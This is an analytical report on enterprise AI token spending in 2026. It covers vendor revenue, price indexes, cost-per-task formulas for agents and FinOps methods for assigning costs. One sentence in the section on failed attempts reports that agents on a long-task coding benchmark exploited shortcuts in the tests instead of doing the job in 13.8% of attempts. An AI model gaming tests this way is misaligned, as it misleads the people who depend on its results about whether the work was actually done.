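Technology companies are over-represented among Ramp's customers. About 56% of its customers paid for AI in August, while 22% of US firms reported using it in a Census Bureau survey, according to Inc. Russia (2026), though the first figure is based on payments and the second on survey answers. Ramp's data on individual models come from businesses that use its token-tracking product, a group that Ramp describes as leaning further towards technology. Its card and invoice records would also exclude payments that customers make outside Ramp. Ramp has a commercial interest in worries about AI bills because it sells a way to control them, though Kharazian's main finding is that prices are falling.

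Spending is also concentrated. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. If the other 99% all halved their spending, the total would fall by only 10%, the same as if the top 1% cut theirs by an eighth.

The spending totals can't directly refute a survey that counts every company equally, because a few hundred heavy users could have kept the total rising while nearly nine in ten companies reduced their AI use. Ramp's median figure is a better test of that possibility, and it rose. But the customers it covers are mostly smaller or more technology-minded than the large enterprises in Cloudera's surveys, so the rise may not extend to organizations such as large manufacturers or hospital groups.

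### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's accounts, published in a prospectus for its stock market listing, cover many of the customers that Ramp misses, including businesses around the world. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue for the second and third quarters and for the first nine months. Subtracting the two quarters from the nine-month total gives first-quarter revenue. The growth rates are from Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

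| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.84 billion | 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

These figures reflect token bills quite directly. Usage-based pricing brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year ($13.1 billion of $16.3 billion), according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

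Growth of 47% in three months rules out a general collapse in demand for Anthropic's models, but not a stall late in the quarter. Suppose a vendor's monthly revenue had followed token spending at Ramp, starting at 100 in June. It would have risen to 142 in July and reached 144 by September. The third-quarter average would be about 143, more than 40% above June, even though almost all the growth came in July. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with Ramp's flat August and September.

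Existing customers seem to have driven much of the rise. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, including customers who have since cut back or left. Financial Express reported that the number of customers that had brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Both measures cover a full year, so they reflect the long boom better than the slowdown at its end. The largest accounts also dominate retention, so many small customers could have cut back without affecting it much.

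Slower growth could reflect a shortage of computing capacity as well as customers' restraint. Anthropic said in its filing that demand consistently exceeded the capacity available to it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company that can't serve all its customers may grow more slowly even if none of them cuts back. A company about to sell shares has reason to emphasise strong demand, but it also faces legal liability for misleading statements in a prospectus. Anthropic's sharp price cuts in September are harder to reconcile with a shortage, because vendors short of capacity normally have little reason to cut prices unless they fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. Both pressures were probably at work, for different models or at different times.

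Anthropic's revenue is an imperfect measure of enterprise AI use for other reasons too. The totals include consumer subscriptions and sales to start-ups that resell Anthropic's models as part of their own products, and they don't show how many tokens customers used. They also change when a company switches suppliers but uses the same amount of AI, rising if it moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and falling if it moves from Anthropic to an open-weight model.

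### SemiAnalysis's case that the clampdowns are overstated

The strongest challenge to the claim that enterprises are cutting back on AI came before the slowdown. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, interviewed more than 50 AI customers by phone, by message and at a technology conference. Its analysts Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) concluded in *TokenBudgeting* on 30 June that the news reports about companies like Meta and Uber were overstated. They attributed those companies' runaway bills to bad incentives and lax oversight, rather than a lack of worthwhile uses for AI, and didn't find the same problems elsewhere.

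Incentives at Meta encouraged employees to waste tokens. An employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users, and staff competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person accounted for roughly 280 billion. A company can eliminate that kind of use without losing anything it needs, and doing so would barely affect vendors. Huang and colleagues estimated that Meta provided only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, and that most revenue came from heavy users with little reason to cut back.

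Yet many of the companies they interviewed were limiting AI. Most had a hard cap on spending, though at many of them few employees came near it. A large aerospace manufacturer had switched off Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model and a faster, premium mode. A travel-technology company with 1,500 employees and an AI bill of just under $10 million a year had changed its default model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, though staff could still choose Opus. At other companies, some employees drafted their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot, which did not count towards their allowance, before using metered tokens on another model.

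Many of these companies could truthfully have said that they had limited or redesigned some AI uses. The interviews therefore support both a high figure for Cloudera's question and a low one for serious cutbacks. Huang and colleagues dispute the size of the effect on total spending.

Their forecast was only partly right. They saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of 2026, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding revenue from developers' and companies' metered use at the same monthly rate. At Ramp, July matched or exceeded that rate, but August and September fell short. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from $6.84 billion added in the second quarter to $5.40 billion in the third, though this is a rough test because the forecast covered only part of Anthropic's business.

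SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting model to investors and companies, and people who attend an AI conference are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most. Still, open conversations can reveal details that a yes-or-no survey question misses, such as a cap that hardly anyone reaches. The analysts' account of how companies behave has proved more accurate than their revenue forecast. Customers kept using more AI, as the analysts expected, but their spending did not rise much because prices fell.

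### Less use, slower growth or cheaper tokens

The idea that enterprises used less AI fits the evidence worst of the three readings. Token volumes rose at Ramp and OpenRouter, Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and more companies told McKinsey that they were scaling AI up. These records could still miss a fall in use among large, traditional enterprises, but surveys of such companies point mostly to overspending and planned increases.

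"The same use bought more cheaply" is closer, though it understates how much use grew. The evidence best supports slower spending growth, as companies bought many more tokens at much lower prices. From August to October, the growth in tokens and the fall in prices nearly offset each other among Ramp's customers. Their spending had been growing at an extraordinary pace, and it stayed close to its highest level ever.

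Cloudera's 89% fits this reading if most of the changes behind it were modest. Companies that changed their default model or restricted an agent helped lower the average price, and vendors' price cuts lowered it even for companies that changed nothing. None of the records separates the two effects precisely. By the autumn, vendors' cuts seem to have had the larger effect, so much of the reduction in companies' bills would have happened without any redesign.

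## Calculating what an AI deployment costs

What a company pays to settle an insurance claim or fix a bug with AI depends on how many tokens the job takes, how many of them the vendor bills at the cached rate, and how often the result is good enough to use. The average price of a million tokens is therefore a poor guide to it. To calculate the cost per job, a company prices each call to the model, adds up those costs across all its tasks, and divides the total by the number of tasks done acceptably.

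Pricing an agent's calls takes one more rate than the three introduced earlier. Anthropic, for one, charges extra the first time it stores text for reuse, so a call costs

(new input not stored × input rate) + (input stored for reuse × storage rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate)

### Fifty rounds with one agent

Suppose an agent starts a task with c tokens of instructions and documents, and each round adds d tokens to its record. It reads c tokens in the first round, c + d in the second and c + 2d in the third. Over N rounds, its input adds up to

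input tokens = Nc + d × N(N − 1) / 2

The first part is the starting text, which the agent reads N times. The second part is everything the agent adds along the way, and this part grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

If the starting text is 10,000 tokens (c), each round adds 2,000 (d) and the task takes 50 rounds (N), the agent reads 2.95 million input tokens in total. The starting text accounts for 500,000 of these and the additions for 2.45 million, though the record is only 108,000 tokens long when the agent last reads it. Doubling the task to 100 rounds raises the total to 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many.

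At illustrative rates of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the 50-round task costs $9.23 without caching if the model produces 500 tokens a round. Input accounts for $8.85 and output for about 38 cents, or 4% of the total, even though each output token costs five times as much as an input token.

With caching, the vendor charges $3.75 per million tokens to process and store each part of the record once, and $0.30 per million each time the agent rereads it.

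| Part of the bill | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stored on first reading | 108,000 | $3.75 | $0.405 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.30 | $0.853 |
| Output | 25,000 | $15.00 | $0.375 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | $1.633 |

Caching cuts the cost by 82%, to about $1.63, and rereading is still the largest item.

The saving depends on the agent working without long pauses. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, says that stored text stays available for five minutes if the customer pays 1.25 times the input rate to store it, or for an hour at twice the input rate. If the agent waits ten minutes for someone's approval before its last round, text stored under the five-minute option expires, and the vendor has to process 106,000 tokens again at $3.75 per million instead of $0.30. That adds 37 cents, more than a fifth of the bill. If every round followed such a pause, the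 task would cost $11.44, more than it would without caching. Paying for an hour's storage throughout would add only 24 cents.

### The same task at current rates

The $3 and $15 rates apply to Sonnet 4 and other older Anthropic models. In early October 2026, Anthropic listed its newer Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, which happen to match the invented rates in this report's earlier examples. The table shows what the 50-round task costs on four Anthropic models, and the last column gives the cost with five-minute storage.

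| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Task without caching | Task with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | $3.08 | $0.54 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $6.15 | $1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $12.30 | $1.61 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $30.75 | $3.31 |

Opus 5.5's input and output rates are twice those of Sonnet 5.5, but with caching it costs only 48% more for this task because both models have the same cached input rate. On Fable 5, the previous Fable model, cached input cost $1 per million tokens, and the task would have cost $5.44. Cutting that rate alone by 75% reduced the task's cost by 39%. A buyer who compares only the headline input and output rates would miss both effects.

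Other charges can be added to these rates. Anthropic charges 10% more on recent models if the customer wants all processing to stay in the United States. It also charges $10 for every 1,000 web searches and 8 cents for each hour an agent runs on its managed service. Tool descriptions count as input tokens too. The standard set for controlling a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to each request, or 330,000 over 50 rounds. At Sonnet 5.5's rates, those tokens cost 66 cents without caching and 8 cents with it. Large customers may pay less because Anthropic negotiates discounts with them.

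Vendors' pricing examples can understate how much input an agent uses. Anthropic's example is an hour-long coding session on Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 71 cents, more than half of it for output. An agent that rereads a growing record for 50 rounds would use far more input, so a company that scaled up Anthropic's example would set its budget much too low.

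### Paying for failed attempts and for checking

The cost per completed task includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. If each attempt costs t in tokens and h in checking, and a share p of attempts are acceptable, then

cost per completed task = (t + h) / p

This assumes the company retries until it gets an acceptable result. If employees finish the failed tasks themselves, the company should add the cost of their time.

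Suppose the $1.63 agent produces acceptable work 60% of the time, and someone whose time costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt. Tokens cost $2.72 per completed task, but the full cost, including checking, is $11.05. Now suppose a better model costs twice as much per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Its tokens cost $4.08 per completed task, 50% more, but its full cost is $10.33, so the company would save money by choosing it despite the higher token bill.

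Five minutes may be too low an estimate for software. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a Google finding that the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. Bhati's list of costs beyond the model bill also includes security scans, the isolated computers where agents run code, rework, and incidents caused by faulty changes.

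Companies also have to decide what counts as acceptable, which can greatly change the result. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, which estimated that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents had raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Dividing the token bill by saved changes would make the tools look much cheaper than dividing it by releases. Bhati proposes counting a change only once it has passed the tests, reviews and security checks required before it goes into use.

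On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding tasks, attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, and no combination of model and software succeeded more than 30% of the time. At a 30% success rate, attempts of average length would use about 91 million tokens per success. Automatic tests also can't always show whether a task was done properly. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the job. A company that accepted such results would understate its cost per completed task until someone found the faults.

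### How much real agents vary

Real agents are less regular than the one in the example. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, which appeared in April, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems, for a total of 16,000 runs. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software, with tests that show whether a fix works. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All eight used the same agent software, OpenHands.

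An agent's run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle that a model answers in one go. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. When an agent adds a similar amount of text each round, its total input grows quadratically, as in the formula above. This is slower than the "exponential" growth that Bai and colleagues describe.

Input was also the largest expense in dollars, even with caching. The researchers split Sonnet 4.5's runs into five stages, from setup to final checks, and cached input cost the most in every one. In the example, too, rereading costs more than output, at 85 cents compared with 38. In the one run that the researchers traced in detail, rereading added a fairly steady amount to the cost of each round. The expensive rounds in that run were those in which the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote something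 long.

The dollar figures for OpenAI's models may be too high, because the paper's cost formula uses a cached rate of a fifth of the input rate, while its appendix lists a tenth for GPT-5. The token counts don't depend on that formula.

Costs varied even when the same model worked on the same problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another. More runs per problem would probably have produced wider gaps. Differences between problems were larger still, with the most expensive problem using about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

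Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Comparing runs of the same problem controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that spending more makes an agent less accurate. An agent that makes a mistake early will use more tokens and fail more often. Stopping it sooner would save money but wouldn't necessarily produce a correct fix.

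Failed tasks tended to use more tokens than successful ones. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and no model solved 100 others. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500,000 extra tokens per problem on the unsolved group, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. The researchers think the models could not recognise a hopeless task and kept trying. A company that measures token costs only on successful tasks will therefore underestimate t in the formula, and the error will be larger with some models than with others.

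Models also differed in how many tokens they needed for the same work. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy, so a low price per token would not have made it good value.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

How hard a task looks may be a poor guide to what it will cost. Software experts had already estimated how long each problem would take a person, and their estimates were only loosely related to the tokens used. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

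The models were not much better at forecasting their own use. Bai and colleagues let each one inspect the code and then asked how many tokens a fix would take. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between problems. All eight models guessed too low, especially on input. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as doing the task, and those of two older Sonnet models cost more than twice as much as the task.

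These results matter most to someone about to start a single expensive run. A monthly bill is easier to predict because high and low task costs partly cancel out. Even if the standard deviation of the cost per task is as large as the average cost, the average over 1,000 independent tasks has a standard error of about 3%. A company can estimate that average from a few hundred of its own tasks, including failed ones. The forecast is more likely to be wrong because employees run more tasks than planned, or because a change of model affects the cost of every task.

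### Newer models, same rates, different costs

Newer models have overtaken all eight that the researchers tested, and the 2026 models are often more capable without using fewer tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Part of the reason may be a change in how the software splits text into tokens. Since Opus 4.7, the same text has taken roughly 30% more tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI. A company that upgraded would have paid about 30% more to process the same contract, though the price list had not changed.

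Fable 5.1 is a clearer case of costs rising as rates fall. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that it cost $3.69 per task on a broad set of tests, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The two models have the same input and output rates, and Fable 5.1's cached rate is 75% lower. (Tom's Hardware says the cut applies to storing text, but Anthropic's price list shows that it applies to rereading.) The newer model must therefore have used more tokens, which Tom's Hardware attributes to longer reasoning and answers. These tests may involve less rereading than a 50-round agent task, where the lower cached rate would save more.

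By contrast, the cost increase from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 came mostly from higher per-token rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $4,970 with Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Fable 5, which scored 5.7% higher. Fable 5's rates were exactly double, so the two models probably used similar numbers of tokens.

Newer results also support the finding that accuracy levels off. Customers can choose how much effort Opus 5 puts into a task, and on two benchmarks it scored slightly worse at the highest setting than at the next one down, while costing more. The developer of a coding benchmark told The Decoder that one explanation is the model's tendency at higher settings to rewrite code it only needed to correct, since the benchmark counts unnecessary changes as errors. In one case, the model changed a single character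 at the lowest setting but reworked all the code around it at the second-highest. A company might welcome some of those changes, but it would also have to pay someone to review them.

### How a bill rises while prices fall

A company's token bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token

The average price depends on vendors' list prices and on which models the company chooses. In the invented example below, a company starts by buying 60% of its tokens from a model that costs $5 per million and 40% from one that costs $1. The table shows the effect of adding each change to the earlier ones.

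| Change | Average price per million | Tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.40 | 1 billion | $3,400 |
| Vendors cut both prices by 20% | $2.72 | 1 billion | $2,720 |
| The company buys 40% of its tokens from the expensive model and 60% from the cheap one | $2.08 | 1 billion | $2,080 |
| Token use triples | $2.08 | 3 billion | $6,240 |

The average price falls by 39%, but the bill rises by 84%. An IT leader at this company could truthfully report higher costs, even though the vendors cut prices and the company moved work to a cheaper model.

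Token use can triple even if the number of tasks doesn't, because agents also take on longer tasks. If the agent in the example worked for 100 rounds instead of 50, and the vendor halved all its rates, the task would still cost $2.37 with caching, 45% more than before. Tom's Hardware reports that token use across the market rose more than 25-fold in a year. The average price would have had to fall by 96% to keep total spending flat.

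List prices moved little for most of this period. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, many from archived web pages. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of models that stayed on sale fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for how well models scored on benchmarks, Zhu estimated a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). All of that decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, so customers who stayed with the same model gained very little from it. The sharp cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 came after the period Zhu studied.

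It is less clear whether AI became cheaper per completed task. Zhu could not establish a decline after adjusting for quality, but the estimate relies on token counts from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman, who estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They tracked the cheapest way to do a given task, and few companies switch models often enough to get the full savings. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so the data can't refute it.

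Switching models can reduce costs much more than a price cut. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. If a company moved half its tokens from a $3 model to one that cost 90% less, its average price would fall by 45%, even if list prices stayed the same.

Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models, recorded a shift of this kind. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but accounted for 14% of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Those shares imply that an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. The gateway's average price fell by 23.2% in August, but the median cost per token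 fell by 7.6% among teams that used it substantially in both July and August. Much of the drop in the average probably came from new customers and growth in cheap, high-volume uses, though a few very large teams could also have pulled it down.

Buyers also move to more expensive models. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol when it reached Vercel's gateway on 3 September, and two days later it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there.

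### What Silicon Data's index measures

ITPro's coverage of the Cloudera survey treated the LLM Token Expenditure Index as a measure of token prices. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May. ITPro's figure for 25 October was $0.95, 54% lower. The index has kept falling, to $0.79 on 14 November and $0.65 a week later.

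Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* estimates the average price paid for tokens. Silicon Data says it weights providers' prices for more than 320 models by how many tokens customers buy, using volumes observed on gateways like Vercel's and on networks that run models for customers. The index can fall when providers cut prices, when buyers move to cheaper models, or when the set of models or the balance of input and output changes. It may differ from what large companies pay under private contracts, which gateway data would largely miss.

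Calling the index "token prices" can mislead readers into thinking that a 54% fall means their own rates have halved. A company that stayed with one model would have saved only as much as that model's vendor cut its rates. Silicon Data shares the blame with ITPro because it advertises the index as a benchmark for token prices. Yet the company has also warned people not to read the index as a price tag and calls it a proxy for buyers' marginal willingness to pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026). That description is doubtful too, because an average of what buyers paid doesn't show the most they would have paid.

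The index's earlier rise shows how much the choice of model affects cost. The index nearly doubled between its launch in December 2025 and its peak in May, the Los Angeles Times reported. Zhu found that the prices of existing models were almost flat, so buyers must have moved towards more expensive ones. That fits the timing, as employers were urging staff to use AI as much as possible during those months.

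Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, told Phillips that the fall since May came from customers sending work to open models instead of frontier ones, and from the big vendors cutting prices with each new generation. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said that agents' cached input also lowers the average.

Ramp's average price helps to separate these causes because it covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reported that it had fallen 48% from its February peak by late October. Price cuts, caching and moves to cheaper models from the same two vendors can explain that fall, but switching to other companies' open-weight models can't. Together, the first three could also account for much of the decline in Silicon Data's index.

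Different methods can produce very different average prices from much the same market. On 22 October, when Silicon Data's index was below $1, The Grid's *Grid Intelligence Indices* (2026) gave a price of $5.11 per million tokens for the leading models on OpenRouter. The Grid weights each model's list price by how much customers spend on it, which gives expensive models more influence. Dividing its total spending for that day ($32 million at list prices) by its total tokens (28.1 trillion) gives $1.14 per million.

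Even that figure is probably too high for agents, because The Grid assumes that a quarter of all tokens are output and uses public list prices. In the 50-round example, output is less than 1% of the tokens and most of the input is cached. At rates of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, The Grid's assumption gives a blended price of $6 per million, while the agent's tokens cost about $0.55 per million. A company that multiplied its agents' token count by the blended price would overestimate the bill about elevenfold.

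## Tracking AI spending and assigning it to its uses

To work out what a deployment costs, a company has to know which tokens and staff hours went to that deployment. The total bill is easier to find because the company has to pay it. This is probably the main reason for the gap between the 90% of respondents in Cloudera's September survey who said they could measure AI costs at least somewhat accurately and the 27% who said they could do so very accurately. Respondents rated themselves and may have used different standards. But Cloudera, quoted by ITPro, also interprets the results as showing that many organisations understand their costs in general without knowing precisely where the money goes.

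The accounting and consulting firm KPMG asked a different question and got almost the same result. In its survey, 26% of companies had full visibility into their AI spending and half had limited oversight, according to The Decoder's *Most companies are flying blind on AI spending*. Another 22% had no visibility or learned what they had used only when the bill arrived.

Companies faced a similar problem when they began renting computing power from cloud providers, and they developed a practice called FinOps to assign, forecast and control those usage-based costs. A working group at its trade body, the FinOps Foundation, wrote *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*, a detailed guide to doing the same for tokens. The guide is advice from practitioners, and TechInformed cautions that the group's guidance is not evidence that companies have widely adopted these controls or saved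 money with them.

### Recording each call

A program that uses a vendor's model sends an access key with every request, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The simplest way to track spending is to give each application its own key and record which team owns each key. The vendor's reports then split the bill by application without any extra software.

A full record of a call contains the time, the application, the user or team, the model, and separate counts of new input, stored input, cached input and output. It also needs a task number shared by all the calls for the same task. Without that number, a company can add up what an agent cost in a month but can't tell whether a typical task took three calls or 300.

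AI vendors supply part of the data needed to track spending. Anthropic's Usage and Cost API reports tokens by API key, model and workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account), in intervals as short as a minute. The data usually appear within five minutes of a call. OpenAI offers keys tied to particular projects, and Amazon's Bedrock service can include customers' own labels in their cloud bills.

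Vendors can't tell which of a company's products or customers a request was for unless the company labels the request. To add those labels, a company can send all its requests through a gateway, software that sits between its applications and the vendors. The FinOps Foundation suggests starting with the vendors' reports and adding a gateway when a company uses several vendors or wants to trace costs to individual features or people.

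If a developer copies a working key into a second project, the records combine the two projects' costs. The usual sign of a shared key is a bill nobody can fully explain, or charges that continue after the application the key was named for has shut down. Running tests on a live application's key also makes the application look more expensive than it is. Some calls have no key, such as those developers make when trying out prompts by hand in Anthropic's Workbench, and the usage report leaves the key field empty for them.

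Other spending never reaches the records. A developer can open an account with a credit card in minutes, so the working group advises companies to begin by listing every account and payment method. Coding tools need particular care because some send requests with the customer's own key, while with others the vendor makes the calls and the customer sees only what the vendor chooses to report. Some tools can work either way, so two teams using the same tool may find their costs in different places.

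When one AI agent calls another, the cost can be assigned to the wrong team. For example, a sales agent might ask a shared research agent for a profile of each potential customer. The research agent uses its own API key, so the research team appears to be spending more and the sales agent looks cheaper than it is. A sign of this problem is that an agent's costs rise even though its own team hasn't given it more work. If every request carries the original task number, the company can add the research cost back to the sales task.

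Small costs per task can add up to a large total. Industry analyst Jack Gold estimates that agents started by other agents can add tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a transaction, according to Fierce Network's *AI enters cost crunch era as hyperscalers zero in on affordability*. At 55 cents per million tokens, the average for the 50-round agent with caching, an extra 100,000 tokens per transaction would cost 5.5 cents, or about $16,500 a month at 10,000 transactions a day.

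### Matching the records to invoices

The next step is to multiply the recorded tokens by the contract rates and compare the result with the invoice. Taxes, corrections and calls made around midnight on the last day of the month will cause small differences. A large difference means records are missing or the company has applied the wrong rates.

Anthropic's usage report gives tokens by key, but its cost report gives only daily dollar totals, by workspace or type of charge. A company that wants the dollar cost of each key must price the tokens itself and check the sum against the workspace total. It must also price each kind of token separately, because charging all input at the full rate would make the bill for the 50-round agent more than five times the true amount.

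Some charges appear in only one of the two reports. The cost report omits Anthropic's Priority Tier, which has a different billing model, and the usage report omits code execution. A company that relied on only one report could keep missing some charges even if it had labelled every call correctly.

When a company uses AI built into other software, it gets an invoice but no records of individual AI calls to match against it. Ramp found that 14% of traditional software vendors that sell subscriptions now bill for AI on a separate line, up from 8% a year earlier, according to IT Brew. Other vendors may include AI in their general price, which hides its cost from the customer. The first sign of that cost may be a higher renewal quote or a usage fee that grows while the number of employees stays the same.

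One request can also lead to charges from several vendors. Patrick Anderson, a managing director at the consulting firm Protiviti, gave IT Brew the example of asking Microsoft's Copilot for last night's sales. Copilot fetches the figures from Salesforce, finds a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow, and all three companies charge for usage. The customer gets three invoices, possibly in three units, with nothing to link them. If the vendors can't supply detailed usage data, the honest solution is to leave each charge with the team that owns the software and record the AI share as unknown.

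Many vendors sell credits instead of tokens. Suppose a vendor charges $10,000 for a million credits, and a request uses two credits with a small model or 20 with a large one. The number of credits spent doesn't show how many tokens the company used, and the vendor can raise its prices by charging more credits per request while a credit still costs one cent. If 200,000 credits expire, the rest cost the company 1.25 cents each. It is safer to record both credits and dollars, and to convert them into tokens only if the vendor also reports tokens.

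### Sharing out the costs without a label

Even careful companies will have some AI spending that isn't labelled with a use. For example, a company might label $72,000 of its $100,000 monthly invoice. Half of the labelled amount, $36,000, is for an AI customer support agent that resolved 50,000 tickets. Splitting the unlabelled $28,000 in the same proportion assigns the agent another $14,000. The company also spends $20,000 on staff who check the agent's work.

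| What the company counts | Monthly cost | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spending | $36,000 | $0.72 |
| Labelled spending and a proportional share of the rest | $50,000 | $1.00 |
| Both of these and human checking | $70,000 | $1.40 |

A manager could present any of these as the cost of a ticket, and the highest is almost twice the lowest. A company that knows only its $100,000 total might still describe its measurement as "somewhat" accurate. It should at least know which costs its figure includes and how large the error could be before calling it "very" accurate. Here the agent might account for anywhere from none to all of the unlabelled spending, so the full cost is between $1.12 and $1.68 per ticket.

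Proportional sharing is fair if labels go missing at random, for example because the gateway stopped recording for a few hours. More often, the unlabelled spending comes from a particular source. If all $28,000 came from engineers experimenting on an old shared key, the support team would pay $14,000 for work it had nothing to do with.

Proportional sharing also rewards poor labelling. If the support team labelled only $18,000 of its $36,000, the company's labelled total would fall to $54,000 and the team's share of it to a third. The team's charge would drop from $50,000 to about $33,300 for the same AI use, and other teams would pay the difference.

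A better approach is to put unlabelled spending in a separate pool, make one person responsible for shrinking it, and move costs out as people identify them. Companies can also show teams their estimated costs for a few months before charging their budgets. The FinOps Foundation recommends this order, and with 28% of the invoice unlabelled, it would avoid many arguments.

Token spending may be the wrong basis for dividing costs that really are shared. The cost of a gateway depends largely on how many requests it handles. If the support agent sends 90% of the requests but accounts for half the token spending, its fair share of a $10,000 gateway bill is closer to $9,000 than to $5,000. When a company reserves capacity in advance, it makes more sense to charge each team for the amount it requested. Otherwise, a team that requested too much passes part of the cost on to the others.

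### Adding other costs and dividing by results

The $20,000 for human checking is the least certain number in the example. At $30 an hour, it pays for 667 hours, enough to spend four minutes on one ticket in five. If the checks take six minutes, they cost $30,000 and the cost per ticket rises to $1.60. Few companies record this time separately, so timing a small sample of checks may be more useful than improving the token report.

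Checking is harder to measure when it happens during the work, because a programmer's time sheet would normally record it as programming. Bhati calls the cost of reviewing and testing AI's output a "Verification Tax", and cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns.

AI spending also includes the systems around the model, such as the databases it searches, the servers that run the agent's software, and the tools that monitor it. The FinOps Foundation says these often make up 40% to 60% of total spending on features that use agents or search a company's documents. If that were true of the support agent, its $50,000 of tokens would come with $33,000 to $75,000 of other technology costs, and a ticket would cost between $2.07 and $2.90 after checking. The working group gives no measurements to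 support its range, and a simple chatbot should need much less. Still, a company that leaves these costs out may spend months reducing its token bill when it could save more on a database.

Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on using agents to monitor other agents, and on storing the resulting data, than on the original application. He also listed preparing data and writing tests of the agents' behaviour as major costs.

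Data preparation is often a one-off cost, so a company should spread it over the time it expects to use the data. If the company in the example spent $120,000 on preparing its help articles and expects to use them for two years, it should add $5,000 a month, or 10 cents a ticket. It should assign per-user licence fees to the teams that have the seats, whether or not they use them, because assigning the fees only to active users would hide the unused seats.

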